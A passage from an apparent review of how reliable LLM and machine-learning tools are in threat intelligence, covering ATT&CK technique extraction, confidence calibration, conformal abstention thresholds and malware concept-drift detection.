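Precision fell for all four models when they read the full article rather than its description. The figures imply that the experts accepted 99 articles, while GPT-4o accepted 273 from the descriptions and 326 from the full texts. More text apparently gave the models more reasons to call an article relevant. But length may not be the only cause, because a description also leaves out side issues that might distract a model.

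These models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration. They found precision of 0.69 to 0.88 for concrete traces such as file hashes and internet addresses, but only 0.18 to 0.35 for ATT&CK techniques, which are harder because a model often has to infer them from a description of what the attacker did.

Short texts don't solve that second problem. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on single sentences from incident reports, averaging 17.8 words. The best model had an F1 score of only 0.22. The models had to choose from 211 techniques, and a sentence out of context may not contain enough information to identify the right one.

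The evidence on length itself is mixed. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tested how well models find addresses and other traces in malicious scripts, which are small programs, not reports. In longer scripts, the models generally found a smaller share of the traces that a simple pattern search had missed. One model missed more in longer scripts even though it nearly always returned a complete, correctly formatted answer, so an analyst couldn't have spotted the problem from the format.

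*Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 reports on three large attacks and concluded that extraction worked better on longer, more technical reports. But it ranked reports by the number of techniques that a method correctly identified, and a longer report usually describes more techniques. The result is a good reason to collect detailed reports, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that models make more false claims when they read them.

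### Why the wrong answers look right

Mezzi and colleagues suspected that models were confusing the attack in a report with background information. A report on one group often mentions other groups that used the same method, or older attacks by the same group. A report may also seem to contradict itself. For example, one on the group APT37 mentions both a deceptive link and an unknown attack vector.

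*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested this idea on 315 reports from the same collection. It used two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as a stronger comparison. Qian sampled 360 items that the two cheap models had extracted and had two other language models judge whether each item appeared in the report and concerned the attack in question. A third model settled most of the two judges' disagreements.

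Qian estimates that 66% of the items counted as errors were background mentions, 20% concerned the attack but were missing from the answer key, and only about 1% had no support in the text. No human expert checked the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but background mentions would still outnumber unsupported items even if a good many labels were wrong.

An analyst who checks a tool's output by searching the report for the group's name will usually find it, because the model took the name from there. The analyst has to read the surrounding passage to see whether it blames that group for this attack. A tool could help by showing the passage beside each extracted fact, but Qian found that the passages models cited as evidence often did not closely match the report's text.

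Precision was 6% to 7% for vulnerabilities in the test reports, far lower than in the 2025 study. This doesn't mean that newer models are worse, because Qian counted every vulnerability a model listed, while the answer key contained only the main ones. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 per report, and the key had at most two.

### Confidence that a model states in words

A tool can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply, such as "90 out of 100", as text, so the number may not match its token probabilities. This method works with any model and gives one number per fact, however long the name is.

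In Qian's results, the average stated confidence was above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of the items were correct. Calibration errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the cheap models. More than 97% of the cheap models' confidence scores were between 80 and 100, so a rule that sent items scoring below 80 to an analyst would have sent almost none.

The strict answer key explains part of this, since it counts some reasonable answers as wrong. But stated confidence was still far too high when Qian used the more generous labels from the sample. Under the strict key, stated confidence also had a much larger calibration error for vulnerabilities (0.84 to 0.94) than the share of five repeated runs that returned the same item (0.16 to 0.21).

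The two studies don't show that token probabilities are three times as good as stated confidence. Mezzi and colleagues tested one signal with GPT-4o, Qian tested the other with newer models, and they scored the answers differently. A fair comparison would collect both signals for the same facts.

Research outside threat reports makes Qian's finding more believable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a random guesser who reported honest odds. A security team therefore can't assume that the model with the best test results also has the most reliable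 confidence scores.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reached a similar result. It tested how well three models could judge whether their own code was secure, using stated confidence, token probabilities and two methods based on consistency. All three models were overconfident, and changing the temperature made little difference. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to small groups of components inside models, and adjusting a few of them substantially improved calibration. This fix requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

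Models can give well-calibrated estimates in some conditions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. For two of the benchmarks, they estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the results of all the other agents. A model reading a threat report rarely has similar information, such as a record of how often its earlier extractions were right. Providing such a record might help, but none of these studies tested that on threat reports.

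### What commercial models let a tool obtain

The data needed to repeat the 2025 calibration test are hard to get from today's leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns that field empty. It also ignores the random seed, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1. The test's ten repeats at temperature zero are therefore impossible on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

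Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requesting them from the GPT-5 series typically returns an error saying that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had to stop requesting them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked for another way to score confidence. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings vary, particularly for newer reasoning models, so a developer should test the exact GPT-6 model that a tool will use. Qian used GPT-6.1-Sol through intermediary services that removed the probabilities, and so had to rely on stated confidence and repeated runs.

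According to a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Gemini returns token probabilities through an older interface on Google's cloud service, but the newer interface has no setting for them. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can always read these probabilities.

Even where token probabilities are available, they mean less for a reasoning model, which works through the evidence in text before it answers. The probabilities of the final answer's tokens don't reflect the uncertainty in that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the attacker was Group K", the model will write "Group K" in the answer field with a probability near 100%, even if it might have concluded on another run that the attacker was Group L.

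A vendor that upgrades its tool to a newer model may have to replace a confidence score based on token probabilities with one the model states in words. The screen could still show "confidence: 90%", and customers couldn't tell that the number now came from a different source. Vendors should disclose such a change, and security teams should then retest the tool on old reports with known answers, separately for each kind of fact.

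## Matching observed behaviour to known attack techniques

An analyst who labels an intruder's behaviour with the wrong ATT&CK technique may look for the wrong traces and choose the wrong countermeasures. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues, 2025) cites three common errors from a guide by the American cyber defence agency CISA: choosing a technique on too little evidence, overlooking others that would fit, and confusing two similar ones.

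Software can make all three errors, and the main section of ATT&CK now has 706 entries that it could mix up. Behaviour that only loosely resembles an entry is especially hard to match. A tool can return the nearest entry anyway, or abstain and pass the case to a person. ThreatForest (2026) makes this choice using a fixed cut-off for how similar two texts must be, while a method called conformal triage (2026) sets its threshold from past cases with known answers.

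### Measuring how alike two texts are

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that predicts how someone might attack an application. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the application's source code and writes "attack trees", which break an attacker's goal into steps. The system then looks for the ATT&CK technique that best matches each step. The steps are hypothetical, but the same matching method would work on a sentence from an incident report.

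A smaller model, ATTACK-BERT, turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. ThreatForest compares the list for a step, a, with the list for a technique, b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

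Suppose each list had only three numbers. A step has the list (2, 1, 0), technique A has (1, 2, 0) and technique B has (0, 1, 2). All three lists have a length of √5, so the denominator is always 5. The similarity is (2 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 0.8 for technique A and (0 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.2 for technique B.

For each step, ThreatForest keeps up to three techniques with a similarity of at least 0.3 and assigns the most similar one. If no technique reaches 0.3, it assigns none. In the example, it would assign technique A and discard technique B.

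A similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that technique A has an 80% chance of being right. Two texts can be alike because they concern the same product. In one published example, ThreatForest matched a step in which an insider holds permissions for DynamoDB, an Amazon database, to Serverless Execution (T1648), which involves running code on a cloud service. Holding a permission doesn't run any code, but the two probably matched because both texts are about cloud services.

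### What the cut-off controls

Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications, including a travel booking service and software for a car factory. They then varied the cut-off for 1,585 steps, leaving out preconditions such as the insider's permissions.

| Cut-off | Steps given a technique | Share of steps | Most that could be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,585 | 100% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 1,584 | 99.9% | 29% |
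| 0.4 | 1,501 | 94.7% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | 76.8% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 829 | 52.3% | 55% |

The last column depends on a separate check of all 1,683 mappings made at the 0.3 cut-off, including preconditions. Three language-model raters judged whether each technique was a defensible match, and another model reviewed their verdicts and could only lower them. The panel accepted 457 mappings (27%), and the average acceptance rate across the seven applications was about 29%. The column assumes that a higher cut-off removes none of the 457 accepted mappings, so the true figures may be lower.

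Raising the similarity cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4 removes about 5% of the mappings, but at most 30% of the remaining mappings could be right. At 0.6, the tool assigns no technique to nearly half the steps, and at least 45% of the techniques it does assign would still be wrong. The cut-off therefore controls how often the tool answers rather than how often it is right. Leo and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they didn't measure accuracy at each cut-off.

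Nearly every step got a technique at the 0.3 cut-off, partly because the system compares each step with hundreds of techniques, and the best of hundreds of poor matches can easily reach a cut-off that low. The system even assigned techniques to 99 of the 100 preconditions, which aren't things an attacker does. ATT&CK also lacks entries for some attacks on cloud services, so the nearest entry may be wrong however good the text comparison is. The share of accepted mappings ranged from 20% for an application that transcribes meetings to 44% for a chatbot.

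No human expert contributed verdicts to the 29% figure. The raters agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and a model from a different family agreed with the panel on 12 of 14 mappings. This agreement makes the figure a reasonable estimate of what a strict reader would accept, but models may share mistakes that a human would notice.

Claude did better when it named the techniques itself, without the text comparison, and the panel accepted 63% of those mappings. The two results aren't fully comparable, because in that test Claude also wrote its own, shorter attack trees, with about 87 steps per application instead of 240, and those steps may have been easier to label.

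Leo and colleagues also trained a model to classify whether a step matches a proposed technique. On steps that were not in its training data, 76% of the mappings it confirmed were ones the panel had accepted, but it confirmed only 39% of all the accepted mappings. This filter affects how often the tool is right because it was trained on examples of good and bad matches, but it leaves many correct mappings for a person to review.

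Until a tool has such a filter, its screen should label the number "text similarity", not "confidence". ThreatForest instead uses the similarity to help estimate the probability that an attacker would succeed at each step, and its report puts the most probable attack paths first. A poor match can therefore change which path the reader sees first, and the report presents the result as a probability.

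### Mappings as revocable claims

Once a tool has saved a mapping in a database, an analyst may have no way to tell it from a fact that a person checked. Valletta, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-CTI*, propose storing each mapping as a claim that the team can later revoke. The record contains:

- the passage in the report that supports the technique
- the run that produced the mapping, including the models, the prompt and any background text they received
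- the other setups that found the same technique in the same passage
- the reason for trusting the mapping, if there is one
- the version of the database in which it became active

If a team finds a model unreliable, it can mark that model's setups as inactive. The database then recounts the support for every affected mapping and removes from the trusted list any that no longer qualify. It keeps the old records, so an analyst can still find out why the team trusted a mapping last month. Valletta and colleagues built the structure for this but did not deactivate any setups or have analysts review any mappings.

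One study tested agreement between six setups, each pairing one of three small open models with one of two search tools that fetched relevant background text. It ran them on 65 threat reports that people had already annotated. Accepting a technique that any setup had found gave 25.3% precision and 88.2% recall. Requiring all six setups to agree raised precision to 90.6% but reduced recall to 16.3%. Both precision figures reflect lenient scoring, because a technique counted as correct if the annotators had recorded it anywhere in the same report.

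Unlike the similarity cut-off, the stricter rule clearly made the remaining answers more accurate, but it missed five in six of the techniques in the reports. A team might use it to choose mappings that need no review, but not to list everything an attacker did.

The rule for deciding which mappings to trust was much weaker. It accepted a mapping if the human annotations supported it or if as few as two setups agreed on it. Of the 20,209 trusted records, 15,561 had support from the annotations. The other 4,648 (23%) qualified only because setups agreed, and the annotators had not recorded the technique for that report. Some of these may be real techniques that the annotators missed, but by the study's own measure nearly all of them are errors.

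Two setups with different search tools could also agree because they use the same language model. Setups with different models produced more varied answers than setups with the same one, so agreement between different models is probably better evidence. TRACE-CTI lets a team require such agreement, and it counts each setup once, however many times it runs. A useful display would break down the agreement, for example "4 of 6 setups, 2 different models, no analyst review".

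### Disputes over the answer key

All these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that someone knows the right technique. That assumption can be unreliable, as Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues showed in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (October 2026). They reanalysed CTI-REALM, a test for AI agents, by running 26 models on it and examining the scoring. In each of the test's 50 tasks, an agent reads threat reports, identifies the techniques, searches a store of logs and writes a rule to detect the attack.

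The benchmark's answer key lists only one technique for 38 of the 50 tasks, although an attack may reasonably fit several. The benchmark scores mapping by searching everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, for the identifiers in the key. An agent can therefore mention 20 techniques and get full marks if the right one is among them. It gets no credit for naming a sub-technique if the key contains only the broader technique.

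Garg and colleagues instead scored only the techniques attached to the agent's final detection rule. Three language models judged whether each technique matched the key in meaning, even if its identifier differed. If they judged a technique valid but missing from the key, it did not affect the score.

This change reversed the ranking of models with published weights and closed models. On the original score, the median was 0.63 for models with published weights and 0.43 for closed models. On the new score, the median for closed models rose to 0.70, while the other stayed at 0.63. One closed model, GPT-5.6-terra, went from 0.34 to 0.70 for the same work. The new score is also open to dispute, because the judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 89% of the techniques and each judge was also one of the models under test.

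The key also had problems with the logs. The official search returned nothing for 16 of the log tables that the key listed as containing evidence, but the judges found the attack in 9 of those 16. In two tasks, the search filtered on a field that was empty in the relevant events.

Such omissions, like Qian's strict answer key, make a tool look more overconfident than it is. Anyone who publishes a calibration result for technique labels should therefore explain who chose the right answers and whether a case could have more than one.

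### Answering only when one technique remains

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, offers a way to set a threshold with a known error rate. The method, conformal prediction, can go on top of any model that gives each technique a probability. It starts with a nonconformity score, a number for how unlike earlier examples of a class a new case is. Li calculates it from the model's probabilities:

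score = 1 − (probability of the technique / total probability of all attack techniques)

Suppose a model gives an alert a 20% probability of being harmless, 56% of being brute force, 16% of being an exploit and 8% of being a denial-of-service attack. The three attack techniques total 80%, and their shares of that total are 70%, 20% and 10%. Subtracting each share from 1 gives nonconformity scores of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. A lower score means a better fit, so brute force fits best.

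The threshold comes from calibration cases, which are past alerts whose true technique is known. The tool calculates the score of the true technique for each one and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an error target of α, the threshold is the score at this position, rounded up:

position = (1 − α) × (n + 1)

With 99 cases and a 5% target, the threshold's rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the tool puts every technique with a score of 0.75 or less into a prediction set. In the example above, only brute force qualifies. Under Li's rule, the tool answers when the set contains exactly one technique and otherwise passes the alert to an analyst.

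Using the 95th score as the threshold relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new alerts were equally likely to arrive in any order. If this holds, the score of the new alert's true technique is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100 scores. In 95 of those 100 positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true technique at least 95% of the time. The tool can give a wrong answer only when the set omits the true technique, which happens for at most 5% of alerts.

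Li tested the method on 72 combinations of three public network-attack datasets, six open language models and four error targets. Each combination used 200 calibration alerts and five random splits of the data. In 65 combinations, the share of alerts with a wrong automatic answer stayed at or below the target in all five splits. The guarantee covers the average over many splits, not each one, so the seven failures don't contradict it. At the 5% target, the tool correctly labelled 83.4% of alerts on average, with a range of 6.3% to 98.5% across combinations.

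The task was much easier than labelling real intrusions because there were only four techniques, with at most three in any dataset. One dataset had just 26 alerts left for testing after calibration, so its many perfect results are weak evidence. Li also derived the true techniques from the datasets' broad attack categories, which avoids most disputes over the correct labels but barely tests the ability to tell similar techniques apart.

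### When a looser target means fewer answers

A tool with a higher error target doesn't always answer more often. Li's detailed results show this for one model, Qwen-3 8B, on one dataset.

| Error target | Alerts answered | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 1.6% |
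| 20% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

All percentages are shares of all alerts. Going from no abstention to the 1% target lowers correct answers by about 11 percentage points and removes nearly all the wrong ones, which is the usual trade-off. But the 20% target leaves analysts with far more work than the 5% target does.

The target error rate controls how often the true technique is missing from the prediction set. At 20%, the threshold is roughly the 80th score out of 99 instead of the 95th, so a technique must fit better to get into the set. This model was wrong only 3.3% of the time, so for the true technique to be missing in 20% of cases, the tool also had to reject many of the model's correct answers, leaving those alerts with empty sets. A team should therefore try several targets on its own alerts rather than just choosing the highest error rate it can tolerate.

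In this test, the conformal threshold and a confidence cut-off chosen by trial on the same calibration alerts gave almost identical results at the 1% target. The conformal method adds the guarantee, which protects a team from choosing a cut-off that happened to work on a small sample.

### How a tool can meet its target and still be wrong

The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all alerts, including those the tool doesn't answer. That share is a product:

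wrong automatic answers = action rate × error rate among answers

The action rate is the share of alerts that the tool answers. If a tool answers 10% of alerts and half of those answers are wrong, its wrong-answer rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, which meets a 5% target. A tool that never answers meets every target. Li first noticed that a tool could meet its target by not answering when one trained model answered no alerts, although this did not happen again in 20 retrainings.

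Gemma-2 9B was a less extreme case among the language models. It answered only 9.9% of the alerts in a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, and 36.3% of those answers were wrong. It therefore answered 3.6% of all alerts incorrectly, which is below the 5% target. Displaying "Error rate below 5%" would be accurate but would badly mislead analysts, because they see only the answers, 36.3% of which are wrong.

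Li addresses this by also requiring a minimum action rate. Dividing the error target by the action rate gives the highest possible error rate among the answers. With a 5% target and an action rate of at least 80%, that limit is 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25%. With an action rate of 10%, the limit is 50%, which guarantees very little.

A team can only estimate the action rate from a sample, so Li subtracts a margin for chance:

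margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of alerts in the sample, and δ is the accepted risk that the true action rate is lower than the result. When δ is 10%, the margin is 2.7 percentage points for 1,579 alerts but 21 points for 26. Subtracting this margin left 16 of the 18 combinations at the 5% target with an action rate of at least 50%. Measuring the action rate doesn't require knowing the true techniques, so a SOC could check it every day. A vendor that advertises an error target should publish, alongside the target, the action rate and the error rate among answers.

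### Where the guarantee stops

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in security because attackers change their methods, sometimes in response to the defences. Moving a tool to another network also breaks the assumption. In eight tests, Li set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. Wrong answers stayed below 5% of alerts each time, but in one test the tool correctly labelled only 4.3% of alerts and abstained on nearly all the rest, a problem that is at least easy to notice.

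Harmless alerts are a more serious problem, because Li tested only on attacks and the score's formula ignores the probability that an alert is harmless. Suppose a model gives an alert a 98% probability of being harmless, 1.8% of being a denial-of-service attack and 0.2% of being brute force. Denial of service then accounts for 90% of the total attack probability, so with a threshold of 0.75 the tool would report it as the only match. Since most alerts in a SOC don't come from successful attacks, a team should use this method only after something else has established that an attack took place.

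The guaranteed error rate is also an average across techniques. If exploits make up 5% of attack alerts, a tool could mislabel them all and still meet a 5% error target, provided it got everything else right. Reporting the error rate for each technique would reveal this.

### Showing no match and several matches differently

Li's tool abstains when the prediction set is empty or contains several techniques, and sends the alert to an analyst with the top candidates and their scores. The display should show which of the two cases occurred, because the analyst's next step should depend on it.

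| Techniques in the set | What the display could show | What the analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
| One | "Password Guessing (T1110.001)" | Check the evidence as usual |
| Several | "Password Guessing or Password Spraying" | Count how many accounts the attacker tried |
| None | "No known technique fits well" | Describe the behaviour in words and look for missing logs or a newer ATT&CK entry |

When several techniques match, the analyst needs evidence to tell them apart. More events may be enough if the tool had data only from the start of the attack. When no technique matches, a list of the top candidates can do harm because the analyst may be tempted to pick the least bad one.

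Ambiguous matches are probably common. Haque and colleagues found that up to a third of the wrong labels from 29 extraction methods confused one technique with another that had a similar description. About 79% of the confused pairs shared a tactic, ATT&CK's term for an attacker's immediate goal. When all the possible matches belong to one broader entry, the display could show that entry first. For example, "Brute Force" is less specific than "Password Guessing" but is often enough to start a response.

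A broader label also makes a tool look more accurate, because some wrong answers then count as right. When Li tested this with a conventional machine-learning model on 47,425 attack alerts, merging detailed attack types into broad categories hid only about one error at the 5% target. The effect could be larger for techniques that are easier to confuse, so accuracy should be reported separately for detailed and broad labels.

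The set can be empty even when some techniques fit the alert. Li's shares must add up to 100%, so two techniques that both fit well have to split the probability. Suppose the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. If a technique needs a share of at least 25% to enter the set, two qualify and the match is ambiguous. If it needs at least 70%, none qualifies and the set is empty for the same alert.

In the test with Qwen-3 8B, a technique needed a share of 83.6% to enter the set at the 1% target. Two techniques can't both have that much, so the set was empty whenever the tool abstained. It abstained on 14.1% of alerts, and the message "No known technique fits well" would have been wrong for all of them, because each belonged to a technique that the model could have chosen.

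To give this message, a tool needs to score each technique separately, so that all of them can be poor fits at once. Credibility, which researchers use to recognise unfamiliar malware, allows this, as does cosine similarity. A team could use 1 minus the cosine similarity as the nonconformity score and calibrate it on attack steps that analysts had labelled. This would replace ThreatForest's hand-picked threshold of 0.3 with one that has a known error rate. With the current text comparison, the sets might contain dozens of techniques, but a long list would at least show the analyst how little the tool had ruled out.

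## Recognising malware unlike anything in the training data

A classifier that sorts files into harmless and malicious puts every file in one class or the other, even files that resemble neither. Its probabilities have to total 100%, so a poor fit with one class raises the score of the other. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes Transcendent, a system that measures how well a file fits each class separately and withholds the verdict if the file fits the predicted class badly. Researchers still compare newer methods with Transcendent, which improved on a 2017 system called Transcend.

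### Concept drift

Malware classifiers get worse with age because attackers keep changing their software to avoid detection, a problem researchers call concept drift. Strictly, the term means a change in the relation between a file's features and its correct label. For example, if a new malware family uses the same permissions and functions as ordinary apps, features that used to indicate a harmless app no longer do. Security researchers also use the term when certain features become more or less common, or when the share of malicious files changes, because it is hard to tell which change caused a given error.

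A malware classifier can become unreliable quickly. Drebin, the classifier Barbero and colleagues used in their main test, looks for features such as permissions and web addresses in Android apps. After training on apps from 2014, it did worse than random guessing in under a year.

Concept drift also violates exchangeability, the assumption behind Li's guaranteed error rate for technique labels. Transcendent uses similar mathematics but offers no such guarantee. It treats a poor fit as a sign that the assumption has failed.

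### From nonconformity to credibility

Transcendent can calculate a nonconformity score from almost any classifier. For Drebin, the score depends on an app's distance from the boundary between the two classes, and apps near the boundary count as more unusual. For a classifier made of many decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict.

The system then compares the new file with earlier examples of each class:

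p-value = examples of the class at least as unusual as the new file / all examples of the class

Suppose a tool compares a new file with 100 earlier malicious files and 100 earlier harmless ones. If 32 of the malicious files are at least as unusual for malware as the new file, its p-value for "malicious" is 0.32. If 8 of the harmless files are at least as unusual for harmless software as the new file, its p-value for "harmless" is 0.08. The two p-values don't have to add up to 1.

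Credibility is the p-value of the class that the classifier predicted. Transcendent defines confidence as 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. It measures how badly the alternatives fit, so it differs from the confidence score that most tools display. The table compares this file with a second one that the classifier also calls malicious.

| | File 1 | File 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P-value for "malicious" | 0.32 | 0.02 |
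| P-value for "harmless" | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Confidence | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Credibility | 0.32 | 0.02 |

File 2 has the higher confidence because it looks less like harmless software than file 1 does, but it hardly looks like known malware either. If the display showed only "99%", the verdict on file 2 would look more reliable than the verdict on file 1, even though file 2 is less familiar. "Malicious, but more unusual than 98% of known malware" would be much more informative for the analyst.

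Neither number is the probability that a file is malicious. A credibility of 0.32 is ordinary, since about a third of familiar malicious files would score that low or lower. A credibility of 0.02 does not mean a 98% chance that the file is something new, although Barbero and colleagues come close to reading it that way. That chance depends on how many of the incoming files are new. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are new and all of them score 0.02 or less. About 2% of the 9,900 familiar files, or 198, would also score that low, so only about a third of the warnings would be for new files.

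Transcendent sets a separate credibility threshold for each class. It tries many random combinations of thresholds on calibration files with known labels and keeps the one with the best F1 score on the accepted files while rejecting fewer than 15%. When a new file's credibility falls below the threshold for its predicted class, the system rejects the verdict and an analyst can examine the file.

The original Transcend had to train a new classifier for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the Android data. Transcendent's fastest version sets aside one group of files for calibration and takes 11.5 hours. Another version, which takes about three times as long, divides the training data into ten groups, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts a verdict only if most of the ten resulting classifiers pass it.

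### The test on Android apps

Barbero and colleagues collected 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained and calibrated the system on the first year, then tested it on the next four years without retraining. This test was harder than the 2017 test of Transcend, in which researchers combined two separate collections of apps and so made the newer ones unnaturally easy to recognise.

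The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 48 months. The kept apps should have a high score and the rejected apps a low one.

| | One calibration group | Ten groups, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Kept, using credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Rejected, using credibility | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Kept, using ordinary probabilities | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Rejected, using ordinary probabilities | 0.43 | 0.41 |

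Credibility separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones, but ordinary probabilities barely did. In the version with one calibration group, apps that passed the probability threshold had a slightly lower F1 score than apps that failed it. Adding a threshold for Transcendent's own confidence measure raised the F1 score of the kept apps from 0.76 to 0.89 in that version, but hardly changed it in the majority-vote version.

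The F1 score of zero on the apps that the one-group version rejected shows that the classifier would have missed every malicious app among them, which matters more to a security team than its errors on harmless apps. Barbero and colleagues say that it would have been wrong about every rejected app, but the score doesn't show that, because F1 ignores harmless apps correctly classified as harmless.

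The system rejected an average of 26 apps a day, and the rate rose over the years. If the apps arrived evenly, there were about 142 a day, so it rejected roughly 19% of them, more than the 15% limit during calibration. About 14 apps a day were malicious, so even if the system rejected all the malware, at least 12 of the 26 rejected apps were harmless on an average day.

Transcendent's advantage over ordinary probabilities depends on drift. Probability thresholds worked much better in a test on PDF files collected over a few weeks, where the data changed little, though Transcendent still did best. CP-Reject, an earlier method, limits the expected number of errors by assuming exchangeability. On the Android apps, its verdicts were about as accurate for the files it rejected as for those it kept. A team that relies on a guaranteed error rate should therefore also check for drift.

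The choice of nonconformity score also affects how many wrong verdicts get through. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) compared scores for Windows programs when the test data differed from the training data. Rejecting verdicts based on the uncertainty of a group of neural networks let through fewer wrong ones than rejecting them based on plain probabilities.

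Transcendent has held up fairly well on newer malware. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android classifiers and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months ending in December 2024. Cavallaro also worked on Transcendent. Withholding the least certain verdicts lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps for most of the ten classifiers, but raised it for all four versions of Transcendent. The classifier with the highest F1 score never had the most reliable ranking of its own verdicts. When no verdicts were withheld, every method's F1 score fell over time, even though the researchers updated the ten classifiers every month.

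That decline happened because the classifiers aged, not because the warnings failed. Herzog and colleagues did find a problem with the kind of warning used by CADE, a 2021 system. CADE flags apps far from the centre of every known class, on the assumption that errors will be most common there. In their test, the errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances from the centre, which CADE would not flag.

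### A new family that looked familiar

*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) shows how a new malware family can escape notice. It describes a system that names the family of a malicious Windows program. The system reduces each program's features to 32 numbers, arranged so that members of the same family lie close together, and finds the clusters within each family. If a new program lies too far from the nearest cluster, the system flags it as unfamiliar.

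FARM was trained on eight malware families and tested on 500 programs from each of eight others. It flagged 84% of these programs as unfamiliar, including all 500 from the imali family and 499 from wannacry. But it flagged only 98 of the 500 from vobfus, or 20%. It assigned the other 402 to known families, so an analyst would have seen a familiar name and no warning.

FARM placed vobfus programs close to those of fareit and zbot, two families in the training data, perhaps because vobfus often installs malware from both. To test this explanation, Guldemir and colleagues retrained the system without one or both families. Vobfus formed a clearly separate cluster only when both were absent. This supports the explanation, but they judged the separation from plots and did not report how many vobfus programs the retrained systems would have flagged.

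A stricter boundary can catch such a family. In the same study, CADE flagged an average of 96% of the programs from unseen families, and the small spread in its results implies that it caught at least three-quarters of vobfus. However, about 36% of its flags were false, compared with 16% for FARM.

When known malware families changed, FARM's flags helped identify wrong family names but were far from conclusive. FARM flagged 1,277 of 4,000 newer programs from the eight training families. The nearest known family was wrong for 46% of the flagged programs, compared with 6% of the others. A flag therefore gives analysts good reason to check the family name, even though the name is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

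Examples of a new family can fix the problem. Once FARM found a group of at least ten similar flagged programs, it could add them as a new family, but its F1 score for vobfus was still only about 0.6. Retraining on at least 100 programs raised the score to 0.99. Those examples are hard to get when the system doesn't flag most of them.

### Putting a price on rejection

Transcendent decides what to reject after the classifier has given its verdict. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, instead trained a single agent to choose between "harmless", "malicious" and "reject". They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. Right answers earn points and wrong answers lose them, with about ten times as much at stake for malicious apps. The reward for rejecting an app depends on r, the points the agent would have received for its most likely answer:

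- if that answer was right, reward = −cost − 10r
- if that answer was wrong, reward = −cost − 0.1r

Suppose an answer scores 5 points if right and −5 if wrong, and each rejection carries a penalty of 0.1. Rejecting a right answer gives −50.1 points, while rejecting a wrong one gives 0.4. This reward strongly discourages the agent from sending analysts apps that it could have labelled correctly. An earlier version without this reward never rejected anything.

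McFadden and colleagues tested two ways of describing an app, one with 10,000 features and one with 379. The average number of apps rejected each month shows that the cost controlled the workload only loosely.

| | No cost | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2021–2023, 10,000 features | 80 | 53 | 45 |
| Apps from 2021–2023, 379 features | 655 | 630 | 556 |
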